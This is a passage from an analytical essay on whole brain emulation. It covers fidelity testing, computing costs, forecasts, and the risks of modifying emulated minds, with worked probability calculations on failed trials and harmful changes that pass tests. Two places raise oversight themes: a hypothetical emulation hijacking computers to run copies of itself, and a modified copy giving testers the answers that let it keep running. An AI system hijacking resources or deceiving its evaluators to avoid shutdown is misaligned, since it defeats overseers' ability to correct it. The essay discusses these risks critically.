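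Mandelbaum also argues that a lack of consciousness could make emulations useless even as workers. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation without feelings might have no motive to do anything. It might also have no beliefs, since a state counts as a belief partly because it combines with desires to produce action. Its owners would then have a great deal of computing power that they did not know how to direct.

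This part of the argument fits poorly with his starting assumptions. To give emulation its best chance, he grants that every mental event is a physical event and that a computer could in principle compute what neurons do. A program that captured all the relevant physical causes would then send the same signals to its body as the donor's brain would, so it would still get up and go to work, whether or not it felt anything. If an emulation sat idle, the more likely explanation would be that its makers had left out some of the chemistry of motivation, which they could try to add.

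There are also many levels of detail between a bare connectome and a copy of every molecule. Linssen and Koene note that Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap considered eleven, from whole populations of neurons down to single molecules. A model might represent dopamine by its concentration in each part of the brain and by the receptors on each type of cell. Expansion microscopy can already label some of these receptors. Whether such a summary is good enough is again a question of scale separation, which experiments on worms and flies can help answer.

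Mandelbaum's argument is strongest as a warning about how much work emulation would take. Every chemical system that builders add to the model needs its own rules, and many of those rules concern the slow changes that researchers understand least. This weakens the main reason for expecting emulation to be easier than designing a mind from scratch, though it does not make emulation impossible.

### Testing whether a copy is faithful

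Builders would also need to know when they had included enough detail. Linssen and Koene assume that emulation will succeed and ask how to measure an emulation's fidelity, meaning how closely its behaviour matches the donor's. They recommend testing both the simulated neurons' activity and the emulated person's behaviour.

Tests of neural activity measure how often neurons fire, how regular the intervals are, how closely groups of neurons synchronize, and how the network responds to stimulation. They are good at catching computing faults. For example, if a simulation advances time in steps that are too large, its neurons can start firing in artificial unison. Operators can rerun the same model with smaller steps to see whether the effect disappears. But they could not compare most of the emulation's neurons with the donor's, because no method can record a whole living human brain in that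 detail.

Testers could assess the emulation's behaviour with established psychological tests. In an N-back task, which measures working memory, a person watches a series of letters and responds when one matches the letter a set number of places earlier. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures how well people change strategy when the feedback changes. Testers could also ask about private memories and test the donor's professional skills. The emulation's scores should match the donor's even where those are low, so a dyslexic donor should produce a dyslexic emulation.

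Linssen and Koene acknowledge that there is no agreed set of tests or pass mark, and that even a comprehensive set could not prove an emulation faithful. They also expect being uploaded to change people's personalities and goals, so they suggest testing an emulation immediately, before it has had time to react to its new life.

Early tests could reasonably check the scan and the fast rules, but they would reveal little about the slow ones. A fault in how synapses strengthen might take weeks to appear as poor memory or a flat mood. By then the emulation would have had experiences the donor never had, and the donor would no longer be alive for comparison. Experimenters could study such faults in emulated mice by comparing them with living animals of the same strain. For a particular person, they might never be able to distinguish a fault in the rules from an ordinary change of character.

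### Computing power and the cost of an hour

The level of detail also determines how much computing an emulation needs. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain at normal speed would take 10¹⁸ operations a second if the model simulates networks of individually firing neurons, and 10²⁵ if it also tracks chemical concentrations inside cells.

Current estimates for moderately detailed models fall near the bottom of this range. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model with five compartments per neuron would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, nearly all of them for synapses. The H100, a chip widely used for artificial intelligence, can perform about 67 trillion suitable operations a second, so a straightforward program would need at least 200,000 of these chips.

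Such a program would waste most of its computation, because it would update every synapse 10,000 times a second, while neurons in the cortex typically fire only one to five times a second. An event-driven program, which updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, might realistically reduce the work by a factor of ten to fifty. Less precise arithmetic could halve it again, which would roughly offset the extra computation needed for lasting plasticity, which the original estimate leaves out. The total would then fall to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

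At that point memory becomes the main constraint. The connections, their strengths and the information needed to update them would take up 3 to 5 petabytes, all of which the chips would have to hold in memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 3 petabytes would fill about 37,500 of them. Compressing the data or leaving out the least important synapses might reduce the number to 10,000. At $2 per chip per hour, 10,000 to 40,000 chips would cost $20,000 to $80,000 for each hour that the emulation ran at human speed, or about $125,000 if it needed the full 5 petabytes.

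Newer chips hold up to 288 gigabytes each, so fewer would be needed, though each costs more to rent. Nobody has yet run a model of this kind at human scale. In 2024 researchers simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, but each second of brain activity took about two minutes to compute. If an emulation had to track the chemistry inside cells, at the top of the 2008 range, it would need about 700,000 times as many operations as Zanichelli and colleagues' figure.

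### Forecasts

In his Asimov Press essay, Max Schons, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions, if researchers can first emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take another ten years and the human another 20 to 50. The longest delay would push human emulation to the late 2090s. The highest budget would be in the hundreds of billions, about what imaging alone would cost with present machines.

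Schons seems to have in mind a generic human brain with fixed connections. If so, an emulation that could learn and was recognisably a particular person would take longer. He expects artificial intelligence to greatly speed up parts of the work, but doubts it will speed up the whole project, because so much of the work involves handling tissue. Cultured neurons need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them, and preparing a human brain for scanning takes at least several weeks.

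An older and more precise estimate comes from Anders Sandberg, who, according to Mandelbaum, gave emulation a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2064. Mandelbaum's footnote leads to a working paper that Sandberg wrote in 2014 at the Future of Humanity Institute. The paper uses a Monte Carlo model, in which a computer repeatedly picks values for uncertain quantities, such as the rate of technical progress, and works out when emulation would arrive in each case. The median date was 2064, meaning that emulation arrived by then in half of the simulated futures. The date therefore depends on the ranges that one researcher thought plausible twelve years ago and is not a consensus among neuroscientists.

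## Three ways to make an emulation more capable: speed, copies and changes to the brain

The cost of computing is the main limit on running an emulation faster or copying it. Modifying its brain would cost much less, but someone would have to know what to change.

### Speed

Sotala (2012) points out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that even a small gain in speed adds up. A mind that runs 10 per cent faster than a person's gains more than a month of thinking time every year. An emulation running a thousand times faster would get through a 2,000-hour working year in two hours.

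Speed helps most with work done in the head or on a computer, such as mathematics or programming, and less with work that depends on the outside world. Cultured neurons take at least a month to mature, and a month would feel like 83 years to an emulation running a thousand times faster than a person. Operators could pause the emulation while it waited, but the experiment would take just as long. The same limit applies to what Sotala calls a speed explosion, in which fast-running researchers design faster computers, move onto them and design the next generation sooner still. Each round would take less time than the last until the researchers had to wait for factories to build the machines.

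Speed also does not change the kind of thinking a mind can do. Extra time helps with many hard problems, because people can make notes, check their work and try again. But people fail at some problems because they cannot see how the parts relate, and a faster version of the same person might still fail, only sooner.

Hardware also limits how fast an emulation could run. Computers now gain power mainly by adding processors, which speed up only the work that processors can do side by side. Amdahl's law gives the size of the gain. If n processors can share a fraction f of the work, the program runs

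1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

times as fast as it would on one. When processors can share 99 per cent of the work, a thousand of them make the program about 91 times as fast, and no number can make it more than 100 times as fast. Brains suit this kind of computing because their neurons all work at once, but the chips that simulate them have to keep exchanging spikes. The human-scale simulation of 2024, which needed two minutes for each second of brain activity, would have to run 120,000 times faster to reach a thousand times human speed.

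The earlier estimate for an hour at human speed was $20,000 to $80,000. An hour at a thousand times that speed would cost $20 million to $80 million, even if speed rose in proportion to the number of chips.

Sotala suggests that extra processors might also give a mind something like a larger working memory, so that it could follow more trains of thought at once. In a faithful emulation, however, the extra processors would go unused until someone changed the emulated brain to use them, which would require the same knowledge as any other modification.

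### Copies

Copying saves the time and money it takes to produce a skilled adult. Sotala cites an American estimate of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising a child to the age of 18, and many jobs then require years of training. Technicians could duplicate an emulated engineer in the time it takes to copy a few petabytes of data. But running the copy for 13 hours, at $20,000 an hour for computing, would cost more than raising the child. Until computing became far cheaper, only exceptional donors would be worth copying.

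An emulation that wanted more copies of itself might try to hijack computers to run them. Sotala estimated that a mind could run 12,000 copies on a network of hijacked personal computers a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012. But he assumed that each copy would need only 10¹³ operations a second. The whole network would therefore perform about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, less than half of what a single human emulation would need even with efficient programming.

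Copying can also make one mind more productive without changing its brain. Operators could save an emulation when it was rested and keen to work, run a copy until it tired, and then replace it with a fresh one. The fresh copy would not remember what the tired one had learned, so this would suit short, self-contained tasks better than research that depends on months of accumulated learning.

Large groups of copies would have to coordinate. The economist Mancur Olson showed that members of a large group often leave others to provide what benefits them all, because one person's contribution makes little difference. Sotala thinks copies might avoid this problem if each cared more about the group than about its own survival, but he allows that emulations might cooperate no better than people do.

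Copies of one person would also share that person's blind spots. If the donor would overlook an error in a proof, a hundred copies would probably overlook it too, at least until their experiences diverged. Their agreement would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred different people. The copies could try a hundred approaches to a problem, but only approaches that the donor could think of.

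### What a modification requires

An emulated brain would be easy to alter because it is software. Sotala notes that an emulation could imitate the effects of drugs, neurosurgery and genetic engineering by adjusting its own simulated neurons. This would require no physical surgery, and the emulation's operators could undo a mistake by restarting it from a backup.

Better software has also produced large gains in computing speed. On one production-planning problem, computers became 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. But the programmers knew exactly what the planning software was meant to compute, and nobody has a comparable description of a human mind. Experimenters would need different knowledge to change different parts of the brain.

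**Added neurons.** In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen considers transplanting more than 100 million lab-grown neurons into a living person. That is only about 0.1 per cent of the brain's total and would still require risky surgery. In an emulation, experimenters could add billions. They would have to decide which types of neuron to add, where to put them, which existing neurons to connect them to and how strong to make each connection. If the new neurons fired from the start, they might add noise to circuits that already worked. If they stayed silent, they would do nothing until the brain learned to use them through plasticity, which is slow.

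People with larger brains tend to score higher on tests of cognitive ability. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, put the correlation at about 0.4, so size accounts for roughly 16 per cent of the variation in scores. But these people grew up with the brains they have, so the correlation does not show what would happen to an adult who suddenly acquired more neurons.

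Experimenters might enlarge only the regions that seem most useful for abstract thought, such as the frontal cortex, but they would need to know how the enlarged region's signals would affect the rest of the brain. Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, suggests why. People with it are usually very sociable and talkative, and as children they often lack the normal fear of strangers, but they struggle with arithmetic and shapes. The back of their cortex is smaller than usual, while their frontal lobes are relatively spared. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has proposed that frontal signals therefore have more influence than signals from the shrunken areas, so people with the syndrome devote most of their attention and practice to language and social life.

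Deacon's explanation is only a hypothesis, and closer study has found grammatical errors in speech that at first sounds advanced. If he is right, though, changing the relative sizes of brain regions can change a person's character as well as their abilities. An experimenter who enlarged the frontal lobes to improve reasoning might also make the emulation less wary of people who wanted to exploit it.

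Changing an emulation's learning rules so that its synapses strengthen more readily might help it learn faster. Experimenters would first need to know the existing rules, including how they differ between regions and what keeps synapses from strengthening without limit. If synapses change more easily, new learning may also overwrite old memories more easily. If a faster rule made every connection a little stronger, activity could build up until it resembled an epileptic seizure.

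**New connections.** About half of the human brain is white matter, the long fibres that link distant regions, compared with about a tenth of a rodent's brain. Benson-Tilsen infers that fast long-distance communication matters for intelligence, and he suspects problem-solving is limited more by this communication than by the number of neurons. He estimates that a major improvement in a living person would take more than a million new connections. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000, and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record from.

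An emulation would avoid these problems. A programmer could add a million connections by editing a file, and could make them work like real synapses, with signals passing in both directions. Emulation may have its clearest advantage over surgery in this kind of modification. But experimenters would need to know which regions would benefit from a closer link and whether the receiving neurons could use the new signals. Benson-Tilsen hopes that the connected neurons would organize themselves in a useful way. This is plausible in a young brain, but an adult brain may have lost some of the necessary flexibility.

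An emulation could use a calculator or a search engine through a simulated screen, as people already do. Linking the software directly to the brain would bring a bigger gain, because the answer to a calculation could come to mind as easily as a familiar name. To build such a link, programmers would have to know how the brain represents a number or a question. Benson-Tilsen regards this as the fundamental obstacle to using brain-computer interfaces to improve thinking, because nobody knows how to write code that turns neural signals into something a mind would find useful. Emulation would make the signals easier to read, but programmers would still find them just as hard to interpret.

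Sotala speculates about a more ambitious idea, an artificial brain region for understanding computer programs. The visual system lets people recognize a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light. The new region would let a mind see just as directly that two differently written programs do the same thing. Its designers would need to know which features of a program matter and how to pass them to the rest of the brain.

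### Algernon's law

Some critics doubt that many easy improvements exist. In *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) named the argument after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon* and stated it as follows: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." If a simple mutation made people much cleverer without drawbacks, it would probably have occurred already and spread, because its carriers would have had more surviving children. The simple changes still available must therefore have had drawbacks that outweighed their benefits for our ancestors.

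Yudkowsky thought that enhancing one ability would usually mean losing some of another. He imagined stimulating one part of a child's brain so that it recruited neurons from neighbouring parts, making the child brilliant at one kind of thinking and worse at others. Because each part of the brain is tuned to a certain share of resources, the losses could exceed the gain. He still thought the enhancement might be worthwhile, since a few brilliant specialists could solve problems that nobody else could. He granted that the law had exceptions, but he insisted that anyone planning to enhance a brain should know it, because nobody could get around it by accident.

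By 2009 he was much warier. He now argued that each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are. Natural selection has tested human brains over thousands of generations, but only in the range of conditions that our ancestors experienced. A brain may cope well with losing a few neurons but badly with a change that our ancestors never faced. His example was psychosis, which drugs, tumours or lack of sleep can bring on. Researchers suspect that it involves too much dopamine in one part of the brain or too little glutamate in another, an imbalance so slight that they have had trouble finding it.

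Each modification would take an emulation further from the conditions in which its parts evolved. The brain might tolerate the first change, but successive changes could use up that tolerance and cause a later one to fail. Some kinds of madness might also take a long time to appear. Yudkowsky thought safe enhancement would mean altering one part of the brain together with the five that depended on it and the twenty that depended on those. He did not claim this was impossible, but he expected it to require an intelligence greater than ours.

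One reply is that living things are tougher than this suggests. Biologists regard robustness, the ability to keep working despite disturbances, as a basic property of biological systems, and people often recover abilities after a brain injury. If experimenters made small changes and left time between them, an emulation might adapt to each one. Robustness makes disaster less likely, but it doesn't make enhancement easier, because a brain that can compensate for damage may also cancel out an attempted improvement.

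### Three exceptions

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, a separate work from their emulation roadmap, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned the evolutionary argument into a test. For any proposed enhancement, they ask why people have not already evolved it. If nobody can think of a good answer, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback. They identify three kinds of answer that would weaken this suspicion.

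The trade-offs that limited the size of the human brain have changed. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and about 60 per cent in newborns. Food was often scarce for our ancestors, and a baby's head had to fit through the birth canal. A larger brain might therefore have made them cleverer but less likely to survive. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have since relaxed both limits.

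An emulation has no skull and runs on electricity, so neither skull size nor the energy available from food would limit it. However, an emulation with twice as many neurons would need at least twice as much memory. That would be expensive at present prices, but computing could become cheaper, whereas our ancestors could do little to change the size of the birth canal.

This exception has limits. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that sleep has functions besides saving energy, which scientists do not fully understand. Using stimulants to sleep less may disrupt those functions, even if people can now easily replace the energy that sleep saves. An emulation that never slept might save time but gradually lose its ability to form memories.

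Another possible answer is that people want something different from what natural selection favours. Contraception, for example, lowers the number of children people have, which is why no natural equivalent has evolved, but many people want that effect. Happiness may be another example. People soon get used to good fortune and start wanting more, which probably helped our ancestors survive but did not make them content. Someone who wanted to make an emulation better at mathematics could use the same reasoning if they could identify the evolutionary disadvantage and were willing to accept it. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that an unidentified disadvantage might turn out to be a serious medical side effect.

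The remaining kind of answer is that evolution could not have produced the improvement. No animal could have evolved silicon chips to help it think, because living cells cannot make them. In other cases, every small step towards an improvement would have been harmful. People might be better off without an appendix, for example, and a surgeon can remove it in one step. But natural selection may have been unable to shrink it gradually, because a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected.

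Attached software would clearly fall under this exception. A package of changes to an emulation that would each do harm alone but work well together might also qualify. Yudkowsky had already suggested such packages in 1996. Before relying on the exception, experimenters would need to check that evolution could not have reached the same result by another route. Evolution could not have produced a silicon chip, but it might have improved memory in some other way, so a memory chip could still have whatever disadvantage kept human memory from improving.

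Evolution can also be slow. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent would take 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to spread from one in 10,000 copies of a gene to half of them. A few useful variants may therefore exist but not yet be common.

The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected that the test assumes evolution produces better designs than it does. Bostrom and colleagues reply that this mistake would only make people too cautious. If an enhancement passes despite that bias, there is more reason to think it will work. The reply is sound, but passing the test answers only Yudkowsky's 1996 argument. A larger frontal cortex might pass easily, because limits on energy and skull size explain why it did not evolve. It could still upset the balance between brain regions, as Deacon believes happens in Williams syndrome.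 Bostrom and Sandberg accept that an enhancement may pass their test and still fail for other reasons, which may be the greater danger in a brain made of interdependent parts.

### Scaling everything at once

Hanson has suggested changing every part of the brain in the same proportion to avoid upsetting the balance. Experimenters could speed up the whole brain, or add neurons to every region so that the regions kept their relative sizes. They could then search for better proportions. Natural selection could not make neurons much faster or pack many more into a skull, so Hanson sees no evolutionary reason to expect these changes to fail. His proposal also fits his older view that people might copy brains long before they understood them, since it requires little understanding.

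The main objection to speeding up an emulation concerns timing. The brain has no master clock that engineers could turn up. Neurons keep time through their own firing, and many kinds of learning depend on the interval between two events. For example, an animal that feels sick a few hours after eating an unfamiliar food will learn to avoid it, but not if the sickness comes within seconds or after several days. Researchers have traced this to chemical changes in neurons that last up to eight hours. In an emulation running a thousand times faster, eight hours would pass in 29 seconds of real time, so it could no longer connect events in the outside world that happened a few hours apart, except by reasoning.

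Programmers could largely solve this by giving the emulation a simulated world that runs at the same speed as its brain. So Hanson is probably right that uniform acceleration would work for an emulation that spends its time thinking or dealing with others like it. It would work less well for one that had to learn from people and things moving at ordinary speed.

Enlarging the brain in proportion is harder, because it is not clear what should stay in proportion. Suppose that a brain has N neurons with k synapses each, so that the chance of one neuron connecting to another is roughly

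p = k/N.

With 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, k, the number of synapses per neuron, is about 2,000. If experimenters double the number of neurons and keep k the same, p, the chance that any two neurons are connected, falls by half. If they keep p the same instead, each neuron needs 4,000 synapses and the total rises fourfold to 680 trillion. Each neuron then receives twice as much input, so it may fire too often unless experimenters also weaken its synapses or raise its threshold. Larger brains in nature are not simply scaled-up versions of smaller ones, since white matter makes up a tenth of the brain in rodents and half in humans. Hanson's proposal therefore covers many possible experiments, and choosing among them would require some of the knowledge that the proposal was meant to make unnecessary.

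### Mice with better memories

The best-known attempt to enhance an animal's memory worked, but it had a drawback of the kind Algernon's law predicts. Researchers engineered mice, nicknamed "Doogie" mice, to make extra NR2B, a protein that forms part of a receptor involved in strengthening synapses. The mice had better memories than ordinary mice but were also more sensitive to pain. Bostrom and colleagues cite them as an example of an enhancement with an effect that would probably have been a disadvantage in the wild.

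A likely explanation is that the brain uses the same receptor to learn a task and to process pain, so a change to the learning rule would affect both. Experimenters working on an emulation could try to change only the circuits they wanted to improve, but they would first have to know which circuits those were. They would also have to test more than memory, because a maze test would not reveal whether a mouse feels pain more easily.

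We can't tell from one kind of mouse how often enhancements have serious side effects, and this mouse is also evidence that a single change to a brain can improve a useful ability. Some owners of an emulation might accept greater sensitivity to pain in exchange for that improvement, since they could protect its simulated body from injury. But researchers can measure sensitivity to pain in a mouse. If a modification made an emulated person slightly more suspicious or less fond of their friends, an equivalent change in a mouse would be very hard to detect. Animal trials may therefore be least useful for detecting the side effects that matter most in people.

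### Why copying gives little guidance

Steven Byrnes, a researcher in neuroscience and AI safety, describes a brain copied without being understood as an enormous file of numbers that would behave like the donor when a computer ran it. Nobody would know which numbers were responsible for the donor's memory, mood or skill at mathematics. If someone changed a few at random, the emulation would usually stop working properly.

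Byrnes would welcome such a file because its owners could run many fast copies of a kind and clever person but could not turn them into something more dangerous. He sees this limit as a safety feature, but it also makes the file a poor starting point for enhancement.

He doubts, however, that anyone could build it. Builders who don't know what a part of the brain is for cannot easily tell whether their model of it is good enough. He gives the example of the neurons that release the hormone oxytocin during breastfeeding. Every few minutes these neurons fire together, and the resulting pulse of oxytocin makes milk flow. Researchers knew to look for this behaviour, which is simple to describe, and the neurons are unusually easy to study. Even so, it took decades to build a model in which the pulses arise from the properties of individual neurons. The pulses turned out to depend partly on signalling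 chemicals that the neurons release from their dendrites, the branches that textbooks usually describe as receiving signals.

The example also applies to modification. An experimenter with a complete list of a neuron's parts might alter the release of chemicals from its dendrites without realising that this would stop the pulses, because the list describes only how each part affects its neighbours and not what the parts do together. Sotala raises the same possibility for minds in general. Intelligence might follow from a compact theory, and improving it could be fairly easy once someone found that theory. It might instead be a collection of special tricks that experimenters would have to discover one by one.

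Byrnes expects successful builders to work out what each part of the brain does before they emulate it. They would then know enough to attempt large improvements, such as a cortex with ten times as many neurons. But they could just as easily replace a person's normal drives with a single desire to raise a company's share price. They could also use what they had learned to build neuromorphic AI, which Byrnes guesses would arrive within a couple of years of the first emulations. On his account, people would have only a short time to enhance emulations before neuromorphic AI caught up with them.

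He leaves out some possibilities between knowing nothing and knowing nearly everything. Doctors already know roughly what many drugs do to attention and mood without knowing exactly how, and experimenters could imitate those drugs in an emulation. They could also make thousands of copies, give each a different modification, and keep the ones that did best, as Sotala suggests. They could do this without a theory, but they would still need some idea of where to look, because a brain with 170 trillion synapses allows far more possible changes than anyone could test. At $20,000 an hour, running 1,000 copies for 100 hours each would also cost $2 billion, and 100 hours would be too short to reveal many slower problems.

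Geneticists have found many gene variants that are more common in people who score well on intelligence tests. But Benson-Tilsen notes that editing these variants into an adult's brain would have a much weaker effect than changing them before birth, because many of the genes act while the brain is growing. A scan of an adult records a brain that has already finished growing, so to use most of what geneticists know, experimenters would have to simulate how a different brain would have developed from the start. That would produce a new person rather than an improved donor.

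### Why values might drift

Value drift is an unintended change in what a mind cares about, which the mind and its makers may not notice. Benson-Tilsen expects the risk to be much higher for emulation than for the other ways of raising intelligence that he considers. The other methods alter a working human brain, whereas an emulation's builders have to make every part work again in software.

Some of the drift could happen before anyone tried to improve the emulation. The structures beneath the cortex strongly influence what people want, fear and enjoy. Benson-Tilsen says they are also more biologically varied than the cortex, so modelling them accurately would take more work. If builders ran short of time or money, they might produce a good model of the donor's reasoning but a poor model of the feelings that guide it. Such an emulation could solve problems as well as the donor while caring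 less about who benefited.

The way builders filled the gaps would add to the risk. They would copy what they could and choose the remaining settings by trial and error. Many of these details develop in a child through years of life with other people, but in an emulation they would depend on the builders' tests. Suppose engineers try several settings for a poorly understood circuit and keep the one that gives the best scores in mathematics. If one setting made the emulation care less about its family, the emulation might score higher because it spent more time on the problems, and the engineers could select for indifference without intending to.

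Deliberate modifications could shift values in the same way. Many proposals for making emulations more productive involve removing boredom or fatigue. Sotala notes that a worker who never tired would have an obvious advantage. But boredom can help people notice that a task is no longer worth doing, and someone who could not feel it might spend years contentedly working on a pointless problem. Sotala gives a more extreme case, in which an emulation grieving for dead friends edits itself to believe that they are still alive. Afterwards it might not want to undo the change, because it would see nothing wrong.

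An emulation might not notice smaller changes in itself either. In 2009, Yudkowsky warned that a person's goals could shift a little at a time as modifications altered their emotional balance. At each step they would judge the latest change by values that earlier changes had affected. Sotala mentions two precautions. A mind could try to prove mathematically that a modification would not change its goals, or it could make the change to a copy and test the copy thoroughly. A proof would need an exact statement of the goals, which nobody can give for a human brain. Testing is more realistic, since experimenters could ask the modified copy and one restored from a backup the same moral questions. But people's answers to such questions do not always match what they do, and an intelligent copy might realise which answers would let it keep running.

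Ordinary people's values also change, usually without causing alarm. Most adults no longer want what they wanted at fifteen, and few would wish to go back. An enhanced emulation might likewise approve of its new values, but its approval would not be good evidence that no harm had been done, because someone who had lost all empathy might not miss it. People's values usually change through experience and reflection, and people can often explain why they changed their minds. A modification could change what an emulation cared about without giving it any new reason for the change. However, a more intelligent emulation might also find good reasons to revise its values, and less intelligent testers would have difficulty telling those reasons from rationalisations.

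## How many attempts would fail

Some modifications would immediately stop an emulation from working, while others would leave it capable but changed in character. Counting trials gives a rough idea of how much failure the route would involve. A trial is one modification made to one copy, which operators then run long enough to judge the result. The trial fails if the copy does not work or is impaired, distressed or changed in its values.

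Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how often such trials would succeed, and nobody can measure the rate until there is an emulation to modify. Hanson came close in 1994, when he wrote that most "proto-uploads" would probably go mad or attempt suicide. However, he meant early emulations that get an important detail wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, not emulations that were deliberately changed, and he gave no figure. The table that opens *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* has numbers, but Benson-Tilsen says he made them up.

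The inputs to the following calculations are also illustrative. The calculations show how the number of failures depends on the success rate, but they are not evidence of what that rate would be.

### Failures before one success

Suppose that every trial has the same chance p of success, whatever happened in earlier ones. One success then takes 1/p trials on average. All but the last of these fail, so the average number of failures is

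(1 − p)/p.

If one trial in 20 succeeds, p is 0.05 and experimenters should expect 19 failures.

If each trial independently has a probability p of success, the chance that n trials all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 5 per cent, there would be a 36 per cent chance that the first 20 trials all failed. Experimenters who wanted to be 95 per cent sure of at least one success would have to plan for 59 trials.

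Uncertainty about p raises the expected number of failures further. Suppose experimenters think the success rate is equally likely to be 9 or 1 per cent. Their average estimate is still 5 per cent, but they should expect about 10 failures in the first case and 99 in the second, which averages about 55. If there is any chance that a proposed change cannot work, the expected number of failures is infinite. Experimenters would therefore need to decide in advance when to give up.

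### What backups save

A large gain in ability would probably take a series of modifications, each building on the last. Backups, which are stored states from which operators can restart the emulation, make such a series far more practical. Each backup would take up 3 to 5 petabytes, the same as the emulation does in memory. Before each modification, operators save the current version and alter a copy. If the trial fails, they return to the saved version and try something else. *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* compares restoring a person from a backup to returning to a save point in a video game, though whether a life has ended is a separate question.

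With backups, each improvement takes 1/p trials on average, so k improvements take k/p. Without them, any failure sends the experimenters back to the original scan, and they need k successes in a row. Let E(k) be the average number of trials this takes. They first need k − 1 successes in a row, then one more trial, and with probability 1 − p that trial fails and they have to start again:

E(k) = E(k−1) + 1 + (1 − p)E(k).

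Starting from E(0) = 0, this gives

E(k) = (p⁻ᵏ − 1)/(1 − p).

If half of all trials succeed, ten improvements take an average of 20 trials with backups and 2,046 without. About half of the 2,046 trials would succeed, but later failures would erase all of the resulting improvements except the last ten.

| Chance of success per trial | Trials for ten improvements, with backups | Trials for ten improvements, starting over after each failure |
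|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11 | 19 |
| 50% | 20 | 2,046 |
| 20% | 50 | about 12 million |
| 5% | 200 | about 11 trillion |

Without backups, a long series of modifications would be realistic only if nearly every change worked. If failed changes can be undone by restoring a backup, even a 5 per cent success rate would produce ten improvements in about 200 trials, of which about 190 would fail.

Backups help only with failures that someone notices. If testers discovered after the tenth modification that the third had done harm, they would have to go back to the second version and redo eight steps. At a 5 per cent success rate, that would take about 160 trials, or fewer if the changes that had worked before worked again. If they did not know which step caused the harm, they could test the middle version, then the middle one of the half that contained the fault, and so on, which would take up to four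 rounds for ten versions. But if the harm took two years to appear, each round would take two years, unless the testers ran all the versions at once.

### Harm that looks like success

Classifying trials only as successes or failures misses modifications that seem to work but do hidden harm. Suppose that out of 1,000 trials, 50 produce sound modifications, 100 produce modifications that do hidden harm, and 850 fail visibly. If testers catch 90 per cent of the hidden harm and never reject a sound modification, they would accept 50 sound modifications and 10 harmful ones, so one accepted modification in six would be harmful.

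More generally, if a fraction s of trials are sound, a fraction h do hidden harm, and the tests catch a fraction c of that harm, the harmful share of accepted changes is

h(1 − c) / (s + h(1 − c)).

The risk of accepting at least one unsound change grows with the number of changes. If each accepted change has a five in six chance of being sound, all the changes in a series of ten will be sound only about 16 per cent of the time.

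| Share of hidden harm that tests catch | Harmful share of accepted changes | Chance that ten accepted changes are all sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 in 3 | about 1 in 59,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 6 | 16% |
| 99% | 1 in 51 | 82% |
| 99.9% | 1 in 501 | 98% |

A test that catches 90 per cent of hidden harm does badly here because, before testing, hidden harm is twice as common as real success. Raising the success rate would help as much as improving the test. If half of all trials succeeded and 10 per cent did hidden harm, the same test would leave one harmful change in every 51 that passed.

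Stricter tests would also reject some sound changes. If they rejected a fifth of the sound changes and still caught 90 per cent of the harm, the harmful share of accepted changes would rise to one in five. Making the tests stricter is worthwhile only if it removes proportionally more harmful changes than sound ones.

Testers would also have to find out how good their tests were. To be 95 per cent confident that a test catches at least 99 per cent of harmful changes, they would need to try it on 299 changes they already knew were harmful, and it would have to catch every one. They would probably have to create many of these changes by damaging emulations on purpose. They could do this with emulated mice, but they would learn little from mice about whether the test detects a loss of honesty in a person. Even if the test caught all 299, the result would apply only to the types of harm the testers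 had thought to include.

Experiments that show whether a whole emulation works would be extremely expensive. Testing one part at a time would be cheaper, but Benson-Tilsen points out that such tests are hard to calibrate because it is unclear what to compare the part with.

These problems could begin before anyone tried to enhance an emulation. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* quotes Hanson's prediction that developers would try "multitudes of ways to cut corners" to make emulations cheaper to run, while checking that they stayed sane. He expected costs to fall by several orders of magnitude, mostly through many small improvements. If each improvement cut the cost by 10 per cent, it would take 66 of them to cut it a thousandfold. Even if only one accepted change in 51 did hidden harm, the chance that all 66 were harmless would be about 27 per cent. Testers could at least check a cheaper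 emulation against its earlier behaviour, which should be exactly the same, whereas an enhanced emulation is supposed to behave differently.

### Learning, interactions and parallel trials

The assumption that p stays the same is convenient but unlikely to be true, because experimenters would learn from their failures, if only by not repeating them. Suppose they have a list of 20 possible changes and only one works. If they pick at random each time, they should expect 19 failures, but if they cross off each change that fails, they should expect 9.5. They could rule out several more changes at once if they understood why one failed, but otherwise they might learn very little. For example, if an emulation had seizures after a programmer added a million connections, the seizures alone would not show which connections were responsible.

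*Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* describes a way in which learning could speed up dramatically. Let s now stand for a project's stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years of work on emulation design. Let h be the amount of hardware it owns, and e the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Then

ds/dt = h × e(s).

As the researchers learn more, they make emulations more efficient, so the same hardware can run more researchers. If efficiency grows in proportion to knowledge, knowledge doubles at regular intervals. If efficiency grows more slowly than that, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if it grows faster, progress accelerates sharply. A project with ten times as much hardware would learn ten times as fast from the same starting point.

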